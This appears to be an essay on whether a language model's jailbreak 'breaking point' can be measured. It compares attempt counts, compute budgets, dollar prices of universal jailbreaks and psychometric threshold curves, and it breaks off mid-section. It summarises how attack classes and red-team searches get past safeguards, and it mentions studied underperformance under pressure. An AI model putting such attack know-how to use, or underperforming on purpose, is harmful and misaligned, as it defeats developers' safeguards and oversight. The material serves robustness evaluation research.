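# Whether a Language Model's Adversarial Breaking Point Is a Well-Defined, Measurable Quantity

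## What a breaking point is, and what would make it measurable

People commonly use "breaking point" to mean the amount of adversarial effort or pressure at which a language model stops behaving as its developer intended. Developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse some requests, like help with fraud, and to stay honest when users pressure them. Testers try to elicit the unwanted behaviour, and they often summarize the result as the number of attempts, the number of conversation turns or the level of pressure that the model withstood.

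Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers routinely use success rates from adversarial tests to claim that one system is more vulnerable than another, or that a fix made a system safer. Whether a breaking point can support such claims depends partly on the role of chance in how a model writes its reply, and partly on who decides that a reply is a failure.

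### How a model produces a reply, and how testers score it

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* illustrates this with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step with the longer text. An early draw therefore affects everything after it. A reply that opens with an apology will probably continue as a refusal, while another run of the same request may open differently and end in compliance.

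Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters each draw. The program divides every score by the temperature τ before it applies the softmax, so a token *i* with score *u*ᵢ has the probability

P(*i*) = exp(*u*ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ/τ).

At τ = 1 the toy example keeps its original probabilities. At τ = 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at τ = 0.1 it rises to 0.95. At τ = 10 the four words are almost equally likely. As τ approaches zero, the program picks the most likely token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

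The draws come from a random number generator, and the seed is the number that starts it. In principle, the same seed, prompt and settings reproduce the same reply, but commercial services don't guarantee this. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* offers only a "best effort", and OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes the results as "(mostly) deterministic" because the company sometimes changes the configuration of its systems.

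Setting the temperature to zero does not remove the variation either. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces what remains mainly to how busy the server is. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which numbers are added. Because computers round after each addition, a different order can give a slightly different sum, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. An identical batch would give identical output, but no single user controls what else is in the batch.

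The effect also appears in refusals. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models released in 2024 and 2025, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. At temperature 0, between 4.9% and 12% of the requests received different verdicts across seeds, depending on the model. At temperature 1, the range was 12.6% to 23.6%. Some of the variation at temperature 0 came from the scoring, not the models.

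With the leading models of late 2026, outside testers cannot choose the temperature, which controls how random the replies are. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave the setting out of their requests. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* gives the same instruction for any request with reasoning switched on, and reasoning cannot be switched off in GPT-6 Astra. Testers can repeat a request as often as they like, but only at the temperature the company has set.

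A judge decides whether each reply is a failure, meaning that it counts as the unwanted behaviour. The judge may be a person, a simple rule such as a search for certain phrases, or a second language model with written instructions. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the judge as a function that takes a request and a reply and returns 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it did not. Some judges use finer scales, such as Larsen's, which sorted replies into refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. The choice of judge affects the result. For one of the four models, the share of requests with inconsistent verdicts was 32% under one judge model and 27.3% under another. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for these tests, includes 13 judges from earlier research.

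The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that the judge scores as having produced a failure. It depends on what the tester counts as one attack. Suppose a tester sends 100 requests five times each, and the judge finds 30 failures among the 500 replies. If each attempt counts as an attack, the ASR is 6%. If those 30 failures came from 20 different requests, the tester could also correctly report that 20% of the requests succeeded at least once in five attempts. This second figure is usually written ASR@5, or ASR@N for N attempts.

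### Four quantities with one name

Testers use "breaking point" for at least four different quantities, and there is no exchange rate between them.

One way to report a breaking point is as a level of pressure. The tester writes messages that push harder and harder, and reports the level at which the model's behaviour changed. These levels are hard to grade. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) covers three kinds of misbehaviour, including the distortion of information and selective underperformance. It uses sentences to apply pressure, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not calibrate the strength of those sentences across forms of pressure or across risks. On an uncalibrated scale, level 4 comes after level 3 on the tester's list, but it is not guaranteed to be stronger by any particular amount, or to be stronger for every model.

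The number of attempts is easier to count. An attempt is a separate try at a request, normally in a fresh conversation. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical models that receive a request for a defamatory article about a public figure. One complies immediately, while the other refuses nine times and complies on the tenth try. With a budget of ten attempts, both models have an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%, which hides the tenfold difference in effort. Attempts can also differ in kind, because repeating one message ten times is a different test from sending ten messages that the attacker improves after each refusal.

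Turns are exchanges within a single conversation. At each turn the model's input includes the conversation so far, so by the fifth turn the four earlier exchanges may have changed what it is likely to write. A fifth attempt in a fresh conversation has none of that history. Five turns can therefore have quite different results from five attempts, even though both involve the same number of messages.

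Finally, there is the attacker's effort, in computation or in hours of expert work. Ehghaghi and colleagues measure computation in floating-point operations, which are elementary arithmetic steps, and include those used by any helper model and by the judge. They report that the computation required can vary by orders of magnitude between attack strategies, so "ten attempts" may take very little computation or a great deal. An operation count leaves out the hours a skilled person spends thinking up an approach. *AdversariaLLM* measures the effort of searching for a working prompt separately from that of sampling replies, because some attacks need little search and many samples, and others the reverse.

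### The smallest change that fools an image classifier

Research on image classifiers, which are programs that assign a label such as "turtle" to a picture, supplies a precise ancestor of the breaking point. In *DeepFool* (2015), an adversarial perturbation is the smallest change to an image that is enough to alter its label. Write *x* for the image as a list of pixel values, *k*(*x*) for the label that the classifier gives it, and *r* for a change to the pixels. The robustness of the classifier at that image is

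Δ(*x*) = min ‖*r*‖ such that *k*(*x* + *r*) ≠ *k*(*x*),

where ‖*r*‖ is the size of the change.

This definition works because the classifier always gives the same picture the same label. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) describes a classifier as a mapping that divides the space of possible inputs into regions, each with one label, so Δ(*x*) is the distance from the image to the nearest border. The definition also needs a measure of distance, and there are several. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) mentions the Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squares of all pixel changes) and the supremum distance (the largest change to any one pixel).

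A toy example shows how the choice of distance affects the answer. A classifier labels a two-pixel picture "light" if the pixel values add up to more than 1 and "dark" otherwise, so a picture with both pixels at 0.2 is dark. The smallest change that brings this picture to the border is to raise each pixel by 0.3. The size of that change is √(0.3² + 0.3²), or about 0.42, in Euclidean distance and 0.3 in supremum distance. Each distance gives exactly one correct answer, even though the two answers differ.

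The minimum is hard to find for a real neural network. The DeepFool algorithm only approximates it and can miss the smallest change, as *Revisiting DeepFool* explains. In an example from the 2015 paper, two algorithms both caused a picture to be classified as "turtle", using changes of different sizes. The size of any change that alters the classification is an upper bound on Δ(*x*), so a better search can only lower the estimate, while the true value stays the same.

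Text lacks most of what this definition relies on, starting with the distance. Computer vision tests typically limit how far the attacker may move from the original image, but according to *AdversariaLLM*, language models have no natural equivalent of this limit. A tester could count altered words, but the count would be a poor guide to their effect on the output. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that innocent rewrites, like those different users might produce when asking the same thing, can shift the probability of harmful output by multiple orders of magnitude.

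Attackers of language models are also far less constrained than attackers of image models. Limiting how much a picture can change makes sense if the altered picture should still look like the original. Someone who wants harmful text has no reason to stay close to any original wording, and under realistic assumptions they have almost unrestricted control over the input. Without a fixed starting point, testers can't measure a "smallest change", so they measure effort instead, which depends on the attacker's skill and tools as well as on the model.

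Random sampling complicates the definition further because it can in principle produce any token, if only with a small probability. Unless the operator's settings cut off unlikely tokens, the smallest number of attempts that *can* break a model is therefore one for almost any request, which makes that number useless as a measure. A workable definition has to name a probability, for example by using the pressure at which half of all attempts break the model. Psychologists and toxicologists have long drawn curves to find such thresholds. A break is also harder to identify than it was for images, where anyone can check whether two labels differ, because a judge has to decide whether a reply is harmful.

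### Four tests for a breaking point

A breaking point is well defined and measurable if it passes four tests:

1. The tester has fully specified the conditions.
2. A single value exists under those conditions.
3. Repeated measurement recovers that value.
4. The value supports the comparisons that people make with it.

The conditions include both the model and the settings it runs under. Chouldechova and colleagues list the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's messages), the temperature, the method of choosing tokens and the maximum length of the reply. The set of requests, the attacker's resources and the judge are also conditions. Seemingly minor implementation details can change the result substantially. When the *AdversariaLLM* team corrected mistakes in how existing tools converted text into tokens, the ASR rose by up to 28% on some models, with the same model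 weights, requests and attack method.

Even when the conditions are fully specified, the breaking point may not have a single value. If the chance of failure never reaches 50%, there is no 50% point. If it rises above 50% at moderate pressure, falls below it, and then rises above it again, there are several.

A tester learns little from a single run, because the number of attempts before a model fails can vary by chance. A model that fails on one attempt in ten may fail on the first attempt for one tester and on the twentieth for another, even though both report honestly. Comparing models also requires a common unit. If one model breaks after ten attempts and another after ten turns, those figures don't establish which is harder to break, however carefully they were measured.

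The image classifier's Δ(*x*) passes the tests of specification and existence. It does less well on repeated measurement, because different search algorithms return different upper bounds. Testers can compare two classifiers only if they measured both with the same distance on the same images. Even the cleanest case does not fully pass every test, which is a reason not to require that language models do.

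The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), in its international vocabulary of measurement terms, defines "definitional uncertainty" as the part of measurement uncertainty that comes from the limited detail in the definition of the quantity. For example, most people are about a centimetre taller in the morning than in the evening, so "her height" has no exact value to the millimetre, however good the ruler. "Her height, barefoot, at eight in the morning" comes much closer to having one. JCGM adds that definitional uncertainty is the smallest uncertainty achievable in practice for any measurement of the quantity, and that any change in the descriptive detail leads to a different definitional uncertainty.

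"The number of attempts it takes to break this model" is an incomplete definition because it doesn't specify the request, the attacker, the temperature or the judge. Thousands of extra runs would reduce the error due to chance, but they wouldn't settle what is being measured. A tester can reduce the ambiguity by specifying more of these details, but the result will then cover fewer situations.

Researchers hold three views of what a breaking point is. In the first, it is a usable measure of the effort or cost of making a model fail, much as security engineers rate a system by the work needed to breach it. In the second, it is one point on a curve that gives the probability of failure at each dose, where the dose is whatever the tester varies, such as pressure or the number of attempts. In the third, it describes the test more than the model, because the quantity being estimated (the estimand)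 changes with the attacker, the requests and the standard for failure.

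## The case for a single number: how much effort it takes to break a model

Security engineers usually ask how much work it would take to breach a system, because an attacker with unlimited time and money could breach almost any system. The amount of computation an attacker needs to breach a system is called its work factor, and Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that testers should rate language models in the same way.

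In encryption, a 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a modern computer can try them all. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸, too many for any computer to try. Guessing would break both given enough time, so a yes-or-no test of whether they can be broken gives the same result for each, but the work required differs by 26 orders of magnitude.

The argument also applies to language models. Because models sample their outputs randomly, almost any failure is possible, even if improbable, so a developer learns very little from the fact that a model can fail. Attackers have limited resources, and they weigh the effort an attack takes against what they would gain from it. It is therefore enough for a developer to build a model that takes more effort to break than the result is worth to an attacker.

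Companies also need a number to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and governments need one to decide which model to buy. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, suggests in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that governments could write a shared minimum standard into their purchasing rules and use it to direct limited testing budgets. A number tied to a written protocol suits these purposes even if it leaves a lot out. Few drivers get exactly the mileage in official fuel-economy ratings, for example, but buyers can still compare cars because every car goes through the same test.

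### Computation as a measure of effort

Ehghaghi and colleagues turn this argument into a procedure. In each trial, one attack works on one request. At every step it sends the model a prompt, and the judge scores the reply. The trial ends at the first failure, or when it reaches the step budget λ, which is never more than ten. With *N* trials, the risk at budget λ is

R(λ) = (number of trials with a failure within λ steps) / *N*.

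The computation spent per trial, averaged over all trials, is

C(λ) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ Σₜ *c*(*t*),

where *c*(*t*) is the number of floating-point operations in step *t*. For each trial *i*, the inner sum runs from the first step to the first failure, or to λ if there is no failure. Plotting R(λ) against C(λ) as the budget grows from one step to ten gives the risk-compute curve. The breaking point is the average computation at which the risk first reaches a chosen level τ:

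C@τ = min { C(λ) : R(λ) ≥ τ }.

The researchers set τ at 50%. If the risk never gets that high, they record the value as infinity.

Suppose a tester has four requests, and each attempt uses one TFLOP (a trillion operations). The model fails on the first request at attempt 1, on the second at attempt 2, on the third at attempt 5, and never on the fourth. With a budget of two attempts per request, the risk is 50%. The first request took 1 TFLOP and the other three took 2 each, so C@0.5 is the average, 7/4, or 1.75 TFLOPs. C@0.8 is infinite because the risk never rises above 75%.

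Infinity here means only that the risk did not reach the threshold within ten steps. The result is censored, so we know only that the true value is higher than the computation used in the test. Ten steps is a short test for some attacks. *AdversariaLLM* reports an average of 250 candidate prompts per run for one of the same attacks.

The study tests ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, against three classes of attack. Gradient-based attacks use the model's weights to search for text that makes the model more likely to comply. Iterative refinement attacks use a second model to rewrite the request after each refusal. Template-based attacks put the request into ready-made wording. The requests come from two benchmarks, 200 from HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench, and the team ran each combination of model, attack and benchmark with ten random seeds.

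The table gives C@0.5 on HarmBench in TFLOPs, with 95% confidence intervals. It leaves out the tenth model, Qwen3-8B, which the team attacked only with prompts prepared on a smaller model. Those prompts succeeded on 15% of requests, so the C@0.5 for Qwen3-8B is infinite too.

| Model | Gradient-based | Iterative refinement | Template-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, base | 59.3 ± 1.2 | 11.2 ± 0.2 | 9.2 ± 0.2 |
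| Tulu 3 8B, SFT | ∞ | ∞ | 52.4 ± 5.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B, DPO | 521.2 ± 26.6 | 79.9 ± 4.2 | 40.9 ± 2.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B, RLVR | 503.6 ± 14.3 | 72.4 ± 3.4 | 25.7 ± 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 ± 1.0 | 15.5 ± 0.5 | 8.2 ± 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 173.7 ± 6.7 | 33.9 ± 1.4 | 13.4 ± 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 ± 14.5 | 38.9 ± 1.7 | 22.8 ± 1.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | ∞ | 31.3 ± 1.6 | 21.2 ± 0.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189.0 ± 12.3 | 44.8 ± 3.9 | 24.5 ± 1.8 |

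These breaking points repeat well as long as the protocol stays fixed. No interval extends more than 10% above or below its value, and the models rank almost identically on JailbreakBench, with rank correlations of at least 0.98 for each attack. This agreement slightly overstates how repeatable the measurements are, because some JailbreakBench requests come from HarmBench and the same team used the same code and judge for both.

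### What the number picks up

Tulu 3 is a useful test case because the researchers could attack the same model at four stages of its training. The base model has learned only to continue text. It is then trained on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), on pairs of better and worse replies (direct preference optimization, or DPO), and on tasks whose answers a program can check (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR). Developers normally release the last version, but the SFT version was the hardest to break. Under the template-based attack, the compute needed to break the model fell from 52.4 TFLOPs after SFT to 25.7 after RLVR.

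The single-number view is at its strongest here because all three attacks rank the SFT version as most robust and the base model as least robust. A developer could reasonably conclude that the stages after SFT weakened the model. The only doubtful comparison is between DPO and RLVR under the gradient-based attack, where the intervals overlap and the order reverses on JailbreakBench. However, the developer could have reached the same conclusion from the ASR after ten template-based attempts, which rose from 50% after SFT to 90% after RLVR.

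The figure of 52.4 is also more fragile than its interval suggests, because the SFT version's risk only just reached 50% at the end of the test. With a threshold of 55%, the researchers would almost certainly have recorded infinity.

A different problem is that a model's size affects some attacks more than others. Across the three sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the effort required rose 20-fold for the gradient-based attack but only 2.8-fold for the template-based attack. The researchers conclude that size protects well against attacks that take a lot of effort and poorly against those that take little.

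Much of the 20-fold increase comes from measuring effort in operations. Processing *L* tokens with a model of *N* parameters takes about 2*NL* operations, so the same step takes far more computation on the larger model even if that model resists no better. Some of the increase reflects resistance, because the ASR after ten steps fell from 99% to 73%. The whole increase matters to an attacker who has to pay for the computation, but anyone judging how well the model refuses should discount most of it.

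Counting the judge's computation distorts the low end of the scale. A 320-token reply from the 0.5-billion-parameter model takes about 0.3 TFLOPs, while the judge has 8 billion parameters and reads a longer text. By the study's formula, the judge therefore accounts for well over 90% of the 8.2 TFLOPs that the template-based attack needed. Attackers who read the replies themselves would not need that computation.

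### Safety training that raises one breaking point and lowers another

The last two rows of the table are the hardest to reconcile with a single number. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is Qwen3-4B with additional reinforcement learning for safety. Under iterative refinement, this training raised the compute needed to reach 50% risk from 31.3 to 44.8 TFLOPs. Under the gradient-based attack, the original model never reached 50% risk within ten steps, while the safety-trained model reached it at 189.0 TFLOPs. The same reversal appears on JailbreakBench, where the compute needed rose from 37.6 to 59.1 TFLOPs under refinement but fell from infinity to 233.3 under the gradient-based attack.

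Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the reversal to the training data. The developers trained SafeRL against adversarial prompts in ordinary language, while the gradient-based attack finds odd strings of tokens that such training seldom covers. Whatever the cause, whether safety training raised the model's breaking point depends on which attack is used.

Specifying the attack does not always determine which model ranks as more robust. Under iterative refinement, the two risk-compute curves cross, so the original model is more robust than SafeRL at low computation but less robust at higher computation. A tester who chose a low enough risk level would therefore rank the original model above SafeRL instead of below it.

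Averaging over requests also hides differences between categories of harm. Under the template-based attack, the computation needed to break SafeRL varied about fivefold between categories, with harassment needing the most and cybercrime the least. In cybercrime, a unit of computation even produced more risk with SafeRL than with the original model. The model's resistance to requests for abusive messages does not hinder a criminal who only wants help with hacking.

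### The cheapest known attack

A defender of the single number has two replies. The first is to name the attack when reporting the number, as in 44.8 TFLOPs "under iterative refinement", just as chemists report a boiling point "at sea level". This is sound, but it produces a separate breaking point for each attack.

The other reply restores a single number by taking the minimum over attacks. A rational attacker picks the method that needs the least compute, so only that method's compute matters. In every row of the table, this is the template-based attack. It takes 21.2 TFLOPs to break Qwen3-4B and 24.5 to break SafeRL, and their intervals do not overlap. On this reading, safety training made the model about 16% harder to break, and the weakness to the gradient-based attack doesn't matter, because no rational attacker would use 189 TFLOPs when 24.5 is enough.

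I find no fault in that logic so far as it goes.

The minimum effort needed to break a model holds only while the easiest attack keeps working. If a developer blocks the template-based attack, the minimum becomes the effort required by the next easiest one, and a weakness that the old minimum didn't reflect may start to matter.

The larger difficulty is that testers can take the minimum only over the attacks they have tried. The true breaking point is the minimum over every possible attack, and

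minimum over all attacks ≤ minimum over tested attacks.

Adding an attack to the test can lower the measured minimum effort or leave it unchanged, but can never raise it. The measured minimum is therefore an upper bound on the true minimum, just as the size of any change that fools an image classifier is an upper bound on the size of the smallest one that does. The true minimum can be far lower. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues of 12 defences, most of which had looked nearly unbreakable in their developers' tests. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

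Cryptographers face the same limitation, since a cipher's work factor is the effort the best known attack requires. They come to trust the figure after many people have tried for years to find a better attack and failed. A language model doesn't get years of such testing before its release, and its developer may replace it within months.

### A price in dollars

Most decision-makers find money an easier unit than TFLOPs. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates what it would cost to break four leading models in July 2026. The FAR.AI team searched for universal jailbreaks, which they define as techniques that get past a model's safeguards on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or cybercrime. They assembled attacks from 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources, and tried 1,000 random combinations on each model.

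The headline price is total spending divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. It was $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. No combination worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

For those two models the team reports a price above $14,200, which is more informative than reporting an infinite price. The bound comes from a statistical rule called the rule of three. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the share of working combinations could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, because at that rate the chance of 1,000 failures in a row is 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or roughly 5%. An attacker would then need about 333 tries on average to find a working combination, at an estimated cost of $14,200. The bound applies to the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay much less.

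The bound also applies only to this search method. The team left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which they consider particularly effective against the most robust models. Even without adaptive attacks, expert guidance made a large difference. Of 500 combinations chosen by an experienced tester, 385 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 63 of the 1,000 random ones. Other attacks on Claude Fable 5 could therefore cost less than $14,200.

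The same test data can also yield very different prices. In the cyber domain, the headline method gives $24 for Grok 4.5. An attacker who stops at the first success, and who screens each combination cheaply before testing it in full, would expect to pay $206. Without the screening, the expected price is $954, about 40 times the headline figure. For Gemini 3.1 Pro in the same domain, dropping the screening raises the price from $581 to $6,200, which moves its safeguards from the team's "Moderate" band to "Strong".

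When Timm and colleagues varied the settings of their cost formula one at a time, Grok 4.5 was always the cheapest model to break, Gemini 3.1 Pro came next, and the other two stayed above both. This supports using the price to compare models, but not as a market price. The ranking is still an average over domains. In biology, the random search found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 either, so its price there has the same lower bound as the prices of the two strongest models.

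### Hours of expert work and numbers of attempts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has reported robustness in both attempts and hours. An early round of tests, run under its former name, the AI Safety Institute, used attempts. Four models gave harmful responses in 90% to 100% of cases when researchers ran the same attack patterns five times, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*. This kind of figure specifies the attack and the number of tries, but not how much work went into designing the attack. It also cannot distinguish between models once they all score close to 100%.

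The institute's later figures measure the time an expert needs. In UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the effort required to find a jailbreak for biological misuse differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart. This effort is the time the expert takes to find a universal attack with a high rate of compliance. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads one of the institute's red teams (groups that simulate attacks), similarly describes an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. The institute has nevertheless found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested.

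Expert time reflects the thought that goes into an attack, which TFLOPs do not measure. It specifies the type of misuse and the standard of success, but not the expert. A tester who broke the previous version of a model has an advantage, and another tester might need far longer. Davies also stresses that attackers improve as defences do. An unchanged model that took seven hours to break when it was new might take minutes a year later, once the technique is familiar.

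Counting hours of human work also doesn't limit how much work machines do. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a test in which a model refused a request and the institute's researchers then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts. The same article reports that the team recently got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. The difference between those six hours and the seven that Davies mentions doesn't show that models have become slightly easier to break, because the requests and tools may differ. Davies reports that biological misuse took about five hours, while other harmful content took 10 minutes.

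Developers' newest documents divide robustness by type of attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has separate sections for static jailbreaks, multi-turn jailbreaks and prompt injection (instructions an attacker hides in material the model reads). A static test fixes the attacks in advance, so a developer can rerun it on the next model and compare the results. It doesn't measure what an attacker could achieve by adapting to the model's refusals.

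Comparisons between versions affect decisions. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the highlights of OpenAI's November system card, which include a decline in resistance to jailbreaks. OpenAI responded by adjusting the point at which GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol refuse high-risk requests. To make that decision, the company needed to know that the new models did worse than earlier ones on its tests, but not the least effort any attacker would need to break them.

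## The case for a curve: thresholds in psychophysics and toxicology

Ehghaghi and colleagues chose the 50% risk level in C@0.5. At 10% or 90%, the same trials would have given a different breaking point. Psychologists looking for the faintest sound a person can hear, and toxicologists looking for the smallest harmful amount of a chemical, also have to choose a probability. Both estimate a curve first, then find the sound level or dose at which it reaches the chosen probability, and call that the threshold. Because the researcher picks the probability, the curve need not change abruptly at the threshold.

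### The terms of the curve

A listener hears a very faint tone on some trials and misses it on others. The psychometric function gives the probability of the response at each intensity *x*:

p(*x*) = *g* + (1 − *g* − *l*) F(*x*; *a*, *b*).

For a language model, *x* is the dose, such as a level of pressure, and the response is a failure.

F is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, usually in an S shape. Zhang (2025), in *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves*, names the logistic, cumulative Gaussian and Weibull curves as common choices. The logistic is

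F(*x*; *a*, *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(*x* − *a*))).

The threshold *a* is the dose at which F equals one half. The slope *b* sets how quickly F rises. Near the threshold, F rises by about *b*/4 per unit of dose.

The baseline rate *g* is the probability of a recorded failure when there is no pressure. Some of these failures are real, and others are mistakes by the judge. The lapse rate *l* is the share of runs that do not end in a recorded failure however high the pressure. In hearing tests, lapses happen when a listener's attention wanders or they press the wrong button. In tests of language models, lapses may happen because a separate filter blocks some requests at any pressure, or because the judge misses some failures.

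The baseline and lapse rates both affect what the threshold means. With a baseline of 4% and a lapse rate of 20%, the failure probability rises from 4% to 80% and is 42% at *x* = *a*, the midpoint of F. If the lapse rate is above 50%, the curve still has a threshold *a*, but no dose makes the model fail half the time. A tester who reports a threshold should therefore say whether it is the midpoint of F or the dose at which half of all runs fail.

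A logistic curve can arise from the way language models choose tokens. Suppose a reply depends on a single draw between two tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins compliance. The softmax function then makes the probability of compliance a logistic function of the difference between their scores, divided by the temperature. If that difference rises linearly with pressure, the failure curve is exactly logistic. Halving the temperature doubles the slope without moving the midpoint, and at a temperature of zero the curve becomes a step. Real replies depend on many draws, so this model is simplified, but it suggests why gradual curves are a reasonable starting point.

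Toxicologists call their version the dose-response curve. Its midpoint is the median effective dose, or ED50, at which half of the animals show the effect. Each animal usually receives one dose, unlike a listener who hears hundreds of tones, so the curve reflects how much tolerance varies between animals. Tests of language models often mix the two designs. If half of all runs fail at level 6, every request may fail half the time, or half of the requests may always fail and the other half never. Distinguishing these cases requires repeated runs of the same request, because the curve pooled across requests can be the same in both.

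### Fitting a curve to fixed levels

The most direct way to estimate the curve is to choose several levels in advance, run a batch of trials at each, and present them in random order. Psychologists call this the method of constants. Suppose a tester gives a model 20 fresh runs at each of five pressure levels and records 0, 2, 9, 17 and 20 failures. For simplicity, this example assumes that the baseline and lapse rates are zero.

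A maximum-likelihood fit picks the values of *a* and *b* that make the observed results most probable. With *y*ᵢ failures in *n*ᵢ runs at level *x*ᵢ, it maximizes

Σᵢ [*y*ᵢ log p(*x*ᵢ) + (*n*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ) log(1 − p(*x*ᵢ))].

For the logistic curve, the best values are *a* = 6.2 and *b* = 1.1. The table compares the fitted curve with the data.

| Level | Observed failures out of 20 | Failures expected from the fit |
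|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 9 | 8.9 |
| 8 | 17 | 17.6 |
| 10 | 20 | 19.7 |

To find the dose for any other failure probability *q*, invert the curve:

*x*(*q*) = *a* + (1/*b*) log(*q* / (1 − *q*)).

For *q* = 5%, this gives 6.2 − 2.94/1.1, or about 3.5. The midpoint has a standard error of 0.3 and a 95% interval of about 5.6 to 6.8. The 5% level has a standard error of 0.6 and a 95% interval of 2.4 to 4.7. A hundred runs are therefore enough to estimate the midpoint fairly well, but they leave considerable doubt about the level at which failures first become noticeable, which is often what a developer most wants to know.

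The choice of curve adds to that doubt. A cumulative Gaussian fits these results about as well as the logistic and gives almost the same midpoint and 5% level. But for a 1% failure rate, the logistic gives level 2.0 and the Gaussian 2.5, and for a 0.1% rate, they give about zero and 1.3. Twenty runs per level are too few to show which curve is right, so estimating rare failure rates requires many more runs at low levels.

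### Staircases and adaptive methods

The method of constants wastes runs on levels far from the one of interest. The method of limits needs fewer runs. The tester starts at one end of the scale and moves in steps until the response changes. Levitt (1971), in *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics*, warns that the resulting estimate can be substantially biased, and that the bias depends on the starting level and step size.

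The fitted curve above shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the tester makes one fresh run at each level and stops at the first failure. On average, the first failure comes at level 6.9 with steps of two (levels 2, 4, 6 and so on), at 6.0 with steps of one, and at 5.3 with steps of a half. The model is the same each time, but smaller steps give it more chances to fail on the way up.

A staircase avoids most of this problem by reversing direction. In the simple version, the tester lowers the pressure after every failure and raises it after every run without one. The level drifts towards the point where both moves are equally likely, which is the 50% level. Levitt recommends continuing until the direction has changed at least six or eight times, then averaging the peaks and valleys. If the threshold changes gradually, the staircase follows it.

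To find a different point on the curve, the tester changes the rule. Suppose the pressure goes down only after two failures in a row and goes up after any run without a failure. If each run fails with probability *p*, the chance of two failures in a row is *p*². The staircase settles where a move down is as likely as a move up, so

*p*² = 0.5, and *p* = √0.5 ≈ 0.707.

The rule therefore settles at the 70.7% level. The reverse rule, which raises the pressure only after two runs in a row without a failure, settles at 29.3%. Safety testers usually care about even lower levels, which require more runs. To settle near 5%, the tester needs 13 runs in a row without a failure before each step up, since 0.95¹³ is about one half.

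In Bayesian adaptive methods, the tester starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible thresholds and slopes. A program then calculates how much a run at each available level is expected to reduce the uncertainty about them. It runs the level with the largest expected reduction, updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule, and repeats.

For example, suppose the threshold is equally likely to be 4 or 8, and the slope is 1.1. At level 6 the failure probability is 90% in the first case and 10% in the second, so a single failure raises the probability of the lower threshold from 50% to 90%. A run at level 2 is much less informative because it will very likely pass in both cases, and a pass lowers the probability of the lower threshold only from 50% to 47%.

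Testers of a new language model can often use results from the previous version as a prior. In *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of borrowing. One motivating case was psychophysics, where data from earlier participants can speed up the test of a new one. They found that borrowed information can make the results worse when the new case differs from the old ones, and they trained a filter to discard information that conflicts with the results so far. A new model may differ sharply from its predecessor, so testers who borrow old results need a similar safeguard.

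### Swets and the sensory threshold

In a 1961 *Science* article, "Is There a Sensory Threshold?", the psychologist John Swets challenged the belief, once held by many in his field, that the threshold was a real barrier in the senses. On this view, a sound below the threshold had no effect on the listener, and a listener who said "yes" to such a sound was guessing.

The dispute turned on trials with no sound at all. Let *H* be the hit rate, the share of real tones that a listener reports, and *A* the false-alarm rate, the share of silent trials on which the listener reports a tone. If a tone crosses the barrier with probability *s*, and the listener otherwise guesses, then

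*H* = *s* + (1 − *s*)*A*.

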